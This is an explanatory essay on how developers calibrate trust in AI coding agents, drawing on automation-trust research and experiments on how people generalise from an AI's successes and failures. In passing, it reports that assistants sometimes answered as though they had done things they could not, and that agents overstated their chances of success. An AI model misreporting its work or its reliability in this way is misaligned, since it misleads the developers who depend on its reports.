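# How developers infer general competence in coding agents from memorable successes

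## What does well-placed trust in a coding agent mean?

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits a software project's files, runs commands and submits code changes with some independence. Developers give these agents jobs ranging from one-line fixes to rewrites of whole modules, and for each job they decide, often without much thought, how closely to check the result. They commonly remember something impressive the agent did and assume, sometimes correctly, that it can handle the next job too. Researchers studied the same kind of judgement in pilots, ship crews and factory operators long before coding agents existed, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from their work.

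Suppose a developer at a subscription company asks an agent to migrate the test suite, the programs that check whether the product still works, to a newer testing framework. She had set aside most of a week, but the agent finishes in an hour and every test passes. The next morning she asks it to change the billing code so that customers who switch plans mid-month pay only for the days they used. The change looks tidy, and she merges it after skimming it.

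The bills may well come out right, but she may still not have had good reason to expect that. It depends partly on what the agent did in that first hour.

### From request to pull request

A coding agent first searches the repository (the project's files and their change history) for code relevant to the request and forms a plan. Then it edits the code, runs the tests, reads any errors and edits again. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, an agent asked to fix failing tests might run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the suite again. Claude Code can chain dozens of such actions from one instruction and use any command the developer could type into the terminal. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes a similar routine that runs in a temporary environment away from the developer's machine, for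 at most 59 minutes per session. That agent works on a branch, a separate line of changes, and can finish by opening a pull request, which is a proposed code change for others to review before anyone merges it into the project.

A person can step in at several points. GitHub lets users refine the plan before Copilot edits anything, and read the diff (the line-by-line list of changes) before creating a pull request. Claude Code's users can stop it mid-task and choose how often it asks for permission. In manual mode, it asks for approval before each file edit and shell command. In auto mode, an automated classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking the user. Recent versions start in auto mode unless the user changes the setting, so a developer who keeps the default settings will see fewer of the agent's steps than she might expect.

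A developer can undo only some of a coding agent's mistakes. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so that the developer can rewind, but Anthropic warns that this does not cover actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments. For example, rewinding a billing file reverses a bad edit, but it does not refund customers whom the live system has already charged the wrong amount.

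When the agent checks its work by running the tests, a pass is also stronger evidence for the migration than for the billing code. The migration has something close to an answer key, because the tests that passed under the old framework should pass under the new one. The billing tests cover only the cases somebody thought to write down, and the rule about mid-month changes may be in a contract or known only to someone in finance. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, using the example of adding a like button, aptly describes the result of one round of this work as something the agent "believes works".

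### Performance and competence

The developer saw a performance, something the agent did once, but the next morning she relied on its competence, meaning what it can do across a range of jobs. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, has warned for over a decade against inferring competence from performance. He named the mistake in the title of *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015), and Brooks (2017) explained how it comes about.

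People judge each other's competence from small samples, and they are fairly good at it. Brooks notes that if a stranger in a foreign city gives sensible directions, it seems worth asking the same stranger how to pay for the bus. This is reasonable because related human abilities go together, and someone who knows the streets has probably taken the bus. People also generalize from failure. If a hardware store employee sends a customer looking for electrical fittings to the garden tools, the customer concludes that the employee doesn't know the store at all and won't ask them a second question. On Brooks's account, people apply the same habit to machines, so when they hear that an AI system has done some task, they credit it with the general competence of a person who can do that task. In a short later version, *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks writes that the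 resulting estimate is usually "wildly overinflated".

Brooks was right that people generalise from an AI's successes, or at least the habit is easy to recognise, and experimenters have since measured how people do it. Brooks's description of the machines has aged much less well. The 2017 example was image-labelling software that could caption a photo "people playing Frisbee in a park" but could not say whether a person can eat a Frisbee. Current models answer such questions easily. In the *Three Laws* essay, Brooks also denies that language models can reason at all, which is hard to reconcile with agents that carry out hours of technical work unaided. On coding, Brooks (2026) grants "real progress" in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, but still calls the field narrow.

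In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), reported that coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour. Agents have since moved well past that. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, agents inside the company could handle well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities and judged the results. In November OpenAI reported that agents finished, without help, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities are also getting harder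 to measure.

A developer can reasonably give a coding agent a substantial job, but the success rate varies a great deal from one kind of job to another. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, breaks down OpenAI's average by type of job. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at checking on training runs but failed 75 percent of the time at complex inference coding, which is work on the software that runs a finished model for its users. Bengio and colleagues call this pattern "jagged", meaning that a system manages some hard tasks and fails at others that look simpler. Such uneven ability would be very odd in a person, and the habit Brooks describes doesn't allow for it.

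Whether an agent "can do" a task depends on how reliably it must succeed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability. METR gives one figure for 50 percent reliability and another for 80 percent. If a colleague says that an agent "does four-hour tasks" based on the 50 percent figure, the agent fails about half of them.

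### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) provides the standard framework for judging trust in machines. It reviews research on trust between people and applies it to autopilots, process controllers and similar systems. Trust, roughly in Lee and See's sense, is a belief about how well an agent will perform when something is at stake. Strictly, they call it an attitude that rests on beliefs, but the difference matters little here. A developer who generates a throwaway script for fun isn't trusting the agent in this sense, because nothing is at stake if the script fails.

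Reliance is acting on trust, such as by accepting code unchecked. Lee and See distinguish the two because trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it. Workload, time pressure, and people's confidence in their own skill also affect reliance. The developer may have skimmed the billing change because she trusted the agent or because a release was due at five. An observer who sees only the merge cannot tell which, and the two causes call for different remedies.

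Calibrated trust matches how often the agent succeeds at the kind of task in question. Overtrust means expecting more of the agent than its performance warrants, and undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust", means expecting less. They link overtrust to misuse and undertrust to disuse. In a case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a faulty navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In a case of disuse, operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Similarly, a developer who watched a coding agent mangle a database query two years ago might still do every dependency upgrade by hand. Generalizing from one memorable failure in this way is no better founded than generalizing from one memorable success.

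High trust is not necessarily a mistake. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4 percent of a system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers caught 18.7 percent. Lee and See tentatively suggest that people inclined to trust may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do. One surprising result does not establish this, but it is evidence against treating general suspicion as the safe option.

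### Resolution and specificity

A person's trust in an agent can be calibrated on average without distinguishing the tasks it does well from those it does badly. Suppose half of a researcher's requests are training-run checks and half are complex inference code, and the researcher expects the agent to succeed 52 percent of the time at both. With OpenAI's success rates of 79 and 25 percent, that expectation is exactly right on average, but it is 27 points too low for the checks and 27 points too high for the inference code. The researcher will therefore waste time on the checks and let bad inference code through.

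The researcher's trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution, which is how precisely trust distinguishes levels of capability. If *c* is the agent's success rate on some kind of task and *t* is the rate the person expects, calibration is how close *t* is to *c*, and resolution is how much *t* changes when *c* changes. The researcher's *t* does not change. With good resolution, it would span about the same range as the agent's record, from the twenties to the high seventies in percent.

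Trust can be specific to a system's functions or to time and circumstances. Functional specificity is high when a person's trust varies with each function of the system, and low when they have one level of trust for the whole system. Temporal specificity is high when trust follows changes in what the system can do, rather than only its long-run average.

A coding agent's capability can change quickly. At OpenAI the success rate doubled between March and October, so a judgement made in spring was a poor guide by autumn. Capability can also decline within a single session. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so Claude Code summarises the earlier conversation when a long session nears that limit. Anthropic cautions that detailed early instructions may be lost, and recommends keeping lasting rules in a file that the agent loads every session. If the developer said only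 in conversation, at nine o'clock, never to round a charge upwards, the agent may be working without that rule by noon.

Her trust mainly lacks functional specificity. She formed one opinion of the agent from test migration and applied it to billing. As a result, her trust has poor resolution, since she would have expected the same result whether the agent gets this sort of billing change right nine times in ten or four times in ten. She had seen nothing that would tell her which. Time is a smaller worry because the two jobs were one night apart, but it would matter more if she were still citing the migration a year later.

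We can't tell from the story whether she overtrusted the agent. It might be excellent at billing code, in which case her trust matched its capability, but only by luck. Trust seems to be well-placed when it is accurate and rests on evidence that would have looked different if the agent were worse at the job.

Lee and See name three bases of trust. Performance is what the system does and has done, process is how it works, and purpose is what its designers built it for. The developer whose agent migrated her tests cleanly had evidence of its performance on one job, and she inferred from it that the agent works carefully. Such inferences are common, and Lee and See do not object to them in themselves. But they report that trust with a single basis tends to be fragile, so one wrong invoice might take her from merging the agent's code unread to refusing to delegate at all. She could have checked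 the process directly by reading the agent's log to see whether it opened the pricing rules before it edited the billing code.

The framework fits coding agents less neatly than it fits autopilots. An autopilot has named modes, so a pilot can learn to trust one and watch another, whereas a developer gives a coding agent every kind of task through a text box. Chiou and Lee's later review, *Trusting Automation* (2023), addresses increasingly capable automation, but developers still have no manufacturer's list of functions showing where one kind of coding job ends and the next begins. They have to sort the work themselves into task classes, which are groups of tasks similar enough that success on one is good evidence about the others. Dependency upgrades might make one such class. Test migrations and billing changes almost certainly belong in different classes, even though both are coding.

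### When the checking changes too

In *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ask what evidence a developer should want for a patch that fixes a failing test. Under what they call assistive trust, she reads the patch before accepting it. The patch has to be correct and fit the surrounding code, and she has a chance to catch it if it doesn't. Under delegated trust, the agent commits the same patch without review. Correctness still matters, but the consequences of failure matter most, because a subtle error goes unnoticed until it breaks something in production. The framework is conceptual and they have not tested it on working teams, but it describes a part of the billing story that the agent's capability doesn't explain. When the task changed overnight, the developer also moved most of the way from assistive to delegated trust by skimming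 the agent's work, even though errors in the new task would do more harm and the tests would reveal less.

Two familiar failures also do the most harm when a developer only skims a change. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes automation bias as deferring to an automated system even when contradictory evidence is available. Complacency is watching a system less closely than its error rate warrants because it has run well so far. In the billing change, complacency would keep the developer from opening the file that calculates refunds. If she did open it and saw a total that looked off by a day, automation bias would lead her to assume that the agent had a reason.

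## How do people generalise from one thing an AI does well?

People are selective about what they infer from an AI's success. The developer who handed over her billing code had watched her agent migrate a test suite. If she had watched it draft a good press release instead, she might have concluded nothing about its ability to work on billing code. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have measured these inferences, mostly by showing members of the public some of an AI's results and asking them to predict others.

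### What one answer changes

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalisation function" for the rule by which people generalise. Someone sees how a model *f* answered one question, *x′*, and forms a belief, *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*), about whether it will answer another question, *x*, correctly. Subtracting the person's earlier belief, *b*(*x* | *f*), gives the effect of seeing that one answer. In the billing story, *x′* is the migration and *x* is the change to customers' charges.

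To measure the function, the researchers asked people on the survey site Prolific how likely a language model was to get a question right. They then showed each person how a model had answered a different question, and asked again. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard AI tests and covered subjects from law to logic puzzles. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's mind, so the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to pick out pairs that would, and concentrated on those. They collected 18,972 judgements.

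BERT could also predict fairly well which new pairs would change people's beliefs. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that did not, it ranked them correctly about 81 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. A simpler method that used only whether the first answer was right scored 60. So people's generalisations follow regular patterns that depend on what the questions are about. For example, BERT predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry would change expectations about metabolism, but that a right answer about a television sitcom would not change expectations about arithmetic. It also predicted that wrong answers would change beliefs more often than right ones, with an average chance of 46 percent against 32.

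MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*, an article about the study, reports that participants were good at judging whether a person who got one question right would get a related one right, but much worse at judging this for language models. Llama-2 70B worked out an economic quantity correctly, which raised people's expectations for a basic arithmetic problem, but it got the arithmetic wrong. In another case, it kept track of football players swapping positions but failed on an almost identical puzzle.

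### How a better model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues show that such mistakes can make a more capable model less useful. Suppose models A and B both answer every arithmetic question correctly. A can do nothing else, while B can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. B is at least as good as A on every question. A user who tries both sees that A can only do arithmetic and gives it only arithmetic questions, but sees B do multivariable calculus and concludes that it can do any maths. If the user then gives B equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong, while all of A's will be right.

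A model's performance in use is the share of a user's questions that it answers correctly. For a model *f*, this is the sum of *h*(*x* | *f*) · *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) over all questions *x*, where *h* is the share of the user's questions that are question *x*, and *t* is 1 if the model answers *x* correctly and 0 if not. A better model answers more questions correctly, but its user may also ask more of the questions it gets wrong. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point with an economic model, in which the value of an AI depends partly on whether users can find out where it is reliable.

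Whether this happens in practice is less clear. Vafa and colleagues compared eight models using the models' actual answers and BERT's predictions of what people would believe. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569 against 0.466 for Alpaca, a much smaller model. When the researchers weighted mistakes heavily enough to represent a user who wants 99 percent confidence, GPT-4 came last with 0.379 and Alpaca came first with 0.392.

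At that weighting, the score is roughly the average doubt people would have about the questions a model gets wrong. A gap of 0.013 therefore means people would doubt GPT-4 about one percentage point less than Alpaca on the questions each gets wrong. Making fewer mistakes also barely improves GPT-4's score, because the score is divided by a total that at this weighting consists almost entirely of wrong answers. Nobody in the study chose which model to use. The calculus example shows convincingly that a better model can do worse when people use it, but these figures are weak evidence that GPT-4 did.

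### Judging an AI by human difficulty

In the example, B's calculus impresses the user because multivariable calculus is hard for people. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) call this human projection, the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for an AI.

Their model starts from the way people judge each other. An observer assumes that a person's chance of success at a task rises with their ability in the subject, *θ*, and falls with the task's difficulty, *δ*. Suppose a strong student solves 95 percent of easy problems and 60 percent of hard ones, while a weak student solves 80 and 10 percent. The strong student is six times as likely to solve a hard problem, so a success there is strong evidence of ability. Success on an easy problem is weak evidence, since both students usually manage it. Failure is more informative on easy problems, because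 the weak student is four times as likely as the strong one to fail an easy problem but only a little over twice as likely to fail a hard one.

This reasoning is sound for students, and designers of standardised tests rely on it. It becomes unreliable when an observer applies it to an AI without knowing which tasks are hard for the AI. In the model, the observer assumes a task's difficulty is *λ* times its difficulty for humans plus (1 − *λ*) times its real difficulty for the AI, where *λ* runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (complete projection). In an interview for MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux describes the consequence as an overreaction to "both hard successes and easy mistakes".

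To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks where difficulty for humans didn't predict whether the AI would succeed. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school maths test and measured difficulty as the share of adults who got each one wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 solved 82 percent of the problems, compared with 67 percent for the adults. It did about as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones, so the best forecast of its success was the same for every problem.

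The 911 people who made forecasts about ChatGPT gave it about a 90 percent chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65 percent chance of solving the hardest. Their forecasts fell by about 3.2 points for every 10-point rise in human difficulty, roughly half as steeply as forecasts about another person. Their average forecast of 80 percent was almost exactly right, but their forecasts were too high on easy problems and too low on hard ones because human difficulty made no difference to ChatGPT's performance.

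Participants then saw ChatGPT's result on one problem and revised their forecast for another. After a success, the forecast rose by about 1.6 points more for every additional 10 points of difficulty in the solved problem. A success on one of the hardest problems therefore raised the forecast about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest, although neither was especially informative about ChatGPT.

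The developer had set aside most of a week for the test migration because that was how long it would have taken her, so when the agent finished in an hour, it seemed to have done something difficult. But the migration consisted of thousands of similar small edits, which are tiring for a person but not especially difficult for an agent. She may have mistaken a tedious task for a hard one.

### One ability or several

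Human projection doesn't explain how far a good impression of an AI spreads from one subject to another. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) studied this with trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. Each of 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 questions. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI. The researchers chose AI systems whose accuracy in each topic was close to that of the human partners, so participants had no good reason to rate the two differently.

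On average, participants who never learned the real scores expected the AI to beat them by 3 points out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8 points.

Kelly and colleagues analysed the estimates with item response theory, which testing bodies use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In their version, the score a participant expects depends on *a* − *d*, where *a* is how able the participant thinks the partner is and *d* is how hard the participant thinks the questions are for that partner. A model with a separate *a* for each topic predicted participants' later estimates better than a model with a single *a*. So people notice that an AI has strengths and weaknesses. But even after seeing the AI's scores, they thought its four abilities were much more closely correlated than a person's, although the real correlations were about the same for both.

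The effect is clearest among participants whose AI partner did badly. After the first round, they lowered their estimates in all four topics, even maths and video games, where they had already been underestimating the AI.

Aviation psychologists have studied how pilots trust several automated aids of different quality. A pilot may trust all the aids about equally, which is called system-wide trust, or judge each aid on its own record, which is called component-specific trust. Keller and Rice (2010) compared the two in a simulated flight task and found that participants' behaviour was closer to system-wide trust. A coding agent's single text box makes it more tempting to trust the agent equally on every task. Doing so is also somewhat more reasonable than with separate aids, since the same model does every task.

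The closest equivalent for a general-purpose AI is an experiment in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026). In random order, 240 participants worked on three tasks with a simulated assistant, whose accuracy the researchers fixed at 30 percent for grammar checking, 60 percent for travel planning and 90 percent for questions about pictures. For every 10 points higher a participant's estimate of the assistant's accuracy was at the end of one task, their estimate was 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next.

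Biswas and colleagues count any such carryover as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since participants couldn't know this in advance, and a system's record on one task is some evidence about how it will do on another. Some of the carryover may also come from people who give high numbers to everything, although Biswas and colleagues try to adjust for this in their analysis. The experiment shows that people carry trust from task to task, but it can't establish whether they do so too much.

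### How much feedback helps

In a further experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether 117 participants could learn from repeated feedback where an AI does well. For each of 60 maths problems, participants chose a person or the AI to solve it and saw whether their choice succeeded. The problems were labelled blue for grade school or green for high school. People solved 78 percent of the blue problems and 23 percent of the green ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of each. The best policy was therefore to give blue problems to people and green ones to the AI. After the 60 problems, participants decided who should handle ten more of each colour.

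The theory predicts that someone who projects completely will never settle on this split and will end up using the AI for every problem or for none. After seeing the AI beat people on green problems, they conclude that it has more ability and so must also be better on blue ones.

The researchers also varied how human the AI seemed. Half the participants used "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other half used a "black box", which the instructions described without any reference to a person. In the Morgan group, 34 percent gave the AI every problem and 55 percent chose the best split. In the black-box group, the figures were 15 percent and 73 percent. Projection therefore persisted in a substantial minority after 60 rounds of feedback, but most people learned the best split even with Morgan.

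The benefit of the black box is less certain. In an earlier sample of 309 people, it again reduced the share who gave the AI everything, but it did not increase the share who chose the best split. Dreyfuss and Raux think these participants misjudged which problems were hard for people, so they added the school levels to the labels. The black box also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, so some of its effect might be general caution. However, the difference in the share who gave the AI everything remained after Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for those expectations.

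In other experiments, too, feedback only partly corrected people's estimates. In the trivia study, Kelly and colleagues found that estimates changed quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. After 16 sets, participants still rated the accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate people. Biswas and colleagues compared each change of belief with Bayes' rule, which defines how far a piece of evidence should move a belief, depending on how firmly the person already holds it. Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have.

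These people had an easier task than the developer in one respect, because they learned straight away whether each answer was right. The developer might wait weeks for a customer to complain about a wrong invoice, and if nobody complains, she will count the faulty change as another success.

### Losing confidence after an easy failure

If a hard success raises trust too much, an easy failure should lower it too much, because a person who failed at something so simple would probably be bad at the rest. Dreyfuss and Raux found something like this in a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that matches parents' questions to expert-checked answers. Dewey is accurate overall but sometimes picks the answer to a different question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install it is as useless as advice on baby food, but advice on baby food is a much stranger mistake.

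In one study, 905 current or expectant parents saw three good answers from a chatbot, followed by two useless ones. Half the parents saw useless answers that a reasonable person might have given by mistake, and the other half saw stranger ones. Trust fell 75 percent more in the group that saw the strange mistakes. In that group, 39 percent then asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49 percent in the other group. Very few people went on to use it, 1.3 percent of those who saw the strange mistakes and 3.3 percent of the others.

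In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues described a broader reaction of this kind, which they called algorithm aversion. People stop using simple algorithms after seeing even minor mistakes, and judge them more harshly than they would a human adviser, according to the summary in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026). Other researchers have found the opposite, algorithm appreciation, where people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that projection could help explain both findings, since people who project will overrate an AI after some results and underrate it after others.

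But people don't always penalise an AI more for failing at easy tasks than at hard ones. Anthis and colleagues showed 577 adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error and 21 cents after five. Errors on simple diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

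Participants also reacted mildly to errors in general. If the tool kept making errors at the same rate, going from one error in ten to five would reduce the expected reward from 45 cents to 25, but bids fell by only 6 cents. That looks more like the slow learning Biswas and colleagues found than like aversion. One reason may be that participants saw a summary of the tool's errors before bidding, which perhaps drew their attention to the number of errors rather than to which diagrams they were on.

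The evidence that people overtrust an AI after it succeeds at a hard task is somewhat better than the evidence that they undertrust it after it fails at an easy one. In Dreyfuss and Raux's maths experiment, the difficulty of the problem mattered about half as much after a failure as after a success. Failures that seem bizarre may be an exception, as with Dewey.

An AI's failure can also damage the reputation of systems that had nothing to do with it. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* reports four experiments in which people generalised more widely from an AI's error than from a comparable human one, apparently because they thought AI was inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes. Developers in *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) similarly saw narrow thinking as a stage that junior colleagues grow out of, but as a built-in limit of AI. Treating such limits as fixed may be fair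 for one version of an agent, but it is a poor way to predict how the next version will perform.

### From the public to programmers

Nearly all these experiments used members of the public, and many used models that are now years old. The age of the models is probably the smaller problem, because the experiments measure how people reason. Biswas and colleagues still found carryover in 2026, using an assistant whose accuracy they had fixed in advance. Newer models do change the consequences of generalising. If an agent succeeded at almost everything, a developer who trusted it with everything would seldom be wrong. Generalising does the most harm where success rates still differ widely between kinds of work, as they do in OpenAI's figures.

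It's less clear whether programmers reason the same way. A good test would ask developers to predict which of a varied set of coding tasks an agent will complete, then compare their predictions with the results. A search in late 2026 found no such study. The closest is a very small industrial trial, *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), which compared developers' expectations of an agent with their experience over two days. The developer with the least AI experience was the most disappointed. On the second day, only the developer with the most AI experience finished a task with the agent, while everyone finished tasks without it. This fits the idea that experience makes expectations more realistic, but the trial had too few participants to establish it. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes how developers have also misjudged how much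 time AI would save them, though that is a different kind of forecast.

General familiarity with AI doesn't seem to be enough to predict what it will do. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people to make economic choices, such as how much risk to take, and then to predict what GPT-4o would choose for a human user. The predictions leaned towards what people in general chose, and towards each participant's own choice. Participants who had used AI more were no more accurate. A developer could make the same mistake when her request leaves out a detail, such as how to round a charge. If she would never round up, it may not occur to her that the agent might.

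Knowing about code could still help in ways that knowing about chatbots does not. An experienced developer can see that a migration is repetitive, or that a billing rule depends on a contract the agent hasn't read. Human difficulty is also a better guide in programming than it was in the maths experiment. METR's time horizons make sense only because agents tend to succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so a developer has some reason to be impressed when an agent completes a long task, but she goes wrong if she treats length as all that matters. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) recommends looking up how an agent does on tasks of similar structural complexity, instead of relying on its overall score.

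Developers, however, often get worse feedback than the people in these experiments. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) cites research in which developers struggled to tell correct AI output from incorrect output, yet remained confident in their judgement. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined conversations in which users asked for things the model could not do. The model sometimes refused or explained the limit, but sometimes answered as though it had done what they asked. A user who believes such an answer puts more trust in an ability the model doesn't have.

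Asking the agent how likely it is to succeed doesn't help much either. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates that agents gave before, during and after tasks. Some agents predicted a 77 percent success rate but succeeded 22 percent of the time.

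## Why do some successes stay in memory and spread?

In most of the experiments on generalisation, researchers chose which of an AI's results a person saw. A developer deciding at work whether to hand the billing code to an agent relies instead on the results she happens to remember and the ones other people have told her about. Neither is likely to be a fair sample of what the agent has done.

### What comes to mind first

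People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) called this the availability heuristic. It usually works, because common things are easier to recall than rare ones. But famous or dramatic things are also easier to recall, so people who rely on the heuristic tend to make the same mistakes.

Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first letter of a word or as the third. All five are more common in third place, but words that begin with a given letter are much easier to think of. Of the 152 people, 105 said that most of the five letters appear more often in first place.

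In another study, people heard a list of 39 names. Nineteen belonged to famous people of one sex and twenty to less famous people of the other. Those asked to recall the names remembered an average of 12.3 of the famous names and 8.4 of the others. Another 99 people judged whether the list contained more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

Of everything in her month with the agent, the developer remembers the test migration most easily. She may also have asked for twenty small edits and corrected a third of them, but nothing about those corrections would make them memorable.

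Sometimes only one example comes to mind. Tversky and Kahneman imagine a clinician who wonders whether a depressed patient will attempt suicide, remembers one striking former patient who did, and judges the new patient by the resemblance. The clinician should be asking how often patients like this one attempt suicide, but has forgotten most of the cases needed to answer that. Tversky and Kahneman offer this as an illustration and did not test it. The developer's reasoning was similar, since she needed to know how often the agent gets changes like the billing one right and relied on a single morning when it did well.

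Very bad outcomes are memorable too, so availability can also lower trust. A developer whose agent once deleted a database will probably remember the deletion for years.

### Why stories outlast statistics

The developer could look up the agent's success rate on a relevant set of tasks, but she might not remember it for long. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2024) compared how long stories and statistics affect what people believe. Participants received either a story, which described a single case, or a statistic, which summarised many cases. The researchers measured the effect on their beliefs immediately and again a day later.

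The statistics changed beliefs more at first, but after a day their average effect had faded by 73 percent, compared with 32 percent for stories.

Suppose a developer reads a success rate that lowers her expectations of an agent by 20 points, and the same day hears a colleague's story that raises them by 12. If the two effects add up, she ends the day expecting 8 points less than before. By the next day, about 5 points of the statistic's effect remain and about 8 of the story's, so she expects slightly more of the agent than she did originally. At these rates, a story's effect exceeds a statistic's within a day if it starts at more than about 40 percent of the statistic's size.

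The statistic loses its influence mainly because people cannot recall it. Graeber and colleagues found that participants recalled stories more accurately because of their descriptive content. Percentages lack such distinguishing details, so they are easy to confuse with one another. In an earlier version of the paper, prompting people to associate a statistic with some context helped them recall it. Describing a particular failure alongside an agent's failure rate might therefore help a team remember the rate.

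False stories can also have this effect. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) found that people were more confident in beliefs they formed after false stories than after false numbers, even though the beliefs formed after stories were further from what a rational person would have concluded. The effect also appeared among people who said the story had not influenced them.

None of these experiments was about coding agents, and developers look at numbers more often than most people do. Still, their memories probably work the same way as other people's.

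### Learning from other people's screens

Developers also pick up stories from strangers. In the summer of 2022, Cheng, Wang and colleagues interviewed 17 developers who took part in online discussions of AI coding tools (*It would work for me too*, 2022). Those tools mostly completed lines and functions as the user typed.

The developers liked vivid posts that showed the task, the prompt and the result. One decided to try Copilot after watching someone use it on YouTube and thinking, "that's how it would work for me too", but also told the interviewers that one code example was not enough to show that Copilot was good overall. It is reasonable to try a tool because of a video, and this developer evidently knew the difference between trying it and trusting it, though that difference is harder to remember after a month of use.

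The developers also wanted posts about real projects, in several programming languages, that included failures and enough detail about the set-up to repeat the result. Posts often left out set-up details such as the author's editor settings. Some developers could not reproduce what they had seen, and one regarded unverifiable claims as misinformation.

Good posts take a lot of work. The developer who had been won over by YouTube later stayed up until seven in the morning preparing a detailed post about using Copilot on a large project. Few people would do that when the tool performed about as expected, so ordinary results presumably go unreported.

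An exaggerated post can also lead to undertrust. One developer read that Tabnine, another code-completion tool, had written 20 to 30 percent of the code in a file, and expected it to automate much of the job. The developer gave up on it because it mostly finished lines. Another developer watched a video that showed both successes and failures of Kite, a similar tool. That developer expected less and was not disappointed. Warnings spread as well. After reading about a security breach that involved Copilot's code, one developer decided to spend more time on checking.

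Cheng and colleagues' interviews show that developers use other people's experiences to decide what to expect. The researchers did not measure whether those expectations were accurate, so the interviews do not establish their conclusion that online communities help developers build appropriate trust. The participants also already followed such online discussions, and probably would not have done so if they found them useless.

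### Watching developers for bias

Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, observed developers at work rather than relying on self-reports. Fourteen developers, half of them students, each worked on their own project for an hour while thinking aloud. Most used ChatGPT or a similar chat tool rather than an agent. The researchers divided the recordings into 2,013 actions, such as reading code or writing a prompt, and labelled each with any biases they saw in it. To create the labels, they and a cognitive psychologist narrowed a list of 239 known biases to 90 and sorted those into 15 categories.

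They labelled 983 of the actions (48.8 percent) as biased, including 456 of the 808 that involved a language model (56.4 percent) and 43.7 percent of the rest. The paper's abstract gives 56.4 percent as the share of biased actions that involved a model, but the counts in the results put that share at 46 percent.

The most common label for actions involving a model was "instant gratification", which covers choices like accepting code because it runs, without considering later problems. "Memory bias", which includes reacting to whatever comes to mind most easily, was the label for 80 actions. Some developers expected too much because of earlier successes. One asked ChatGPT to add an edit button to a page and assumed it would know his preferred spacing from previous exchanges.

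Fewer than ten of these actions fell under "Generalisation", the category closest to what the billing developer did. In one, a developer stopped using the model for any debugging after it failed to fix a single bug. The low count is not very reassuring, because an hour is too short to see someone carry an impression from one day's work to the next.

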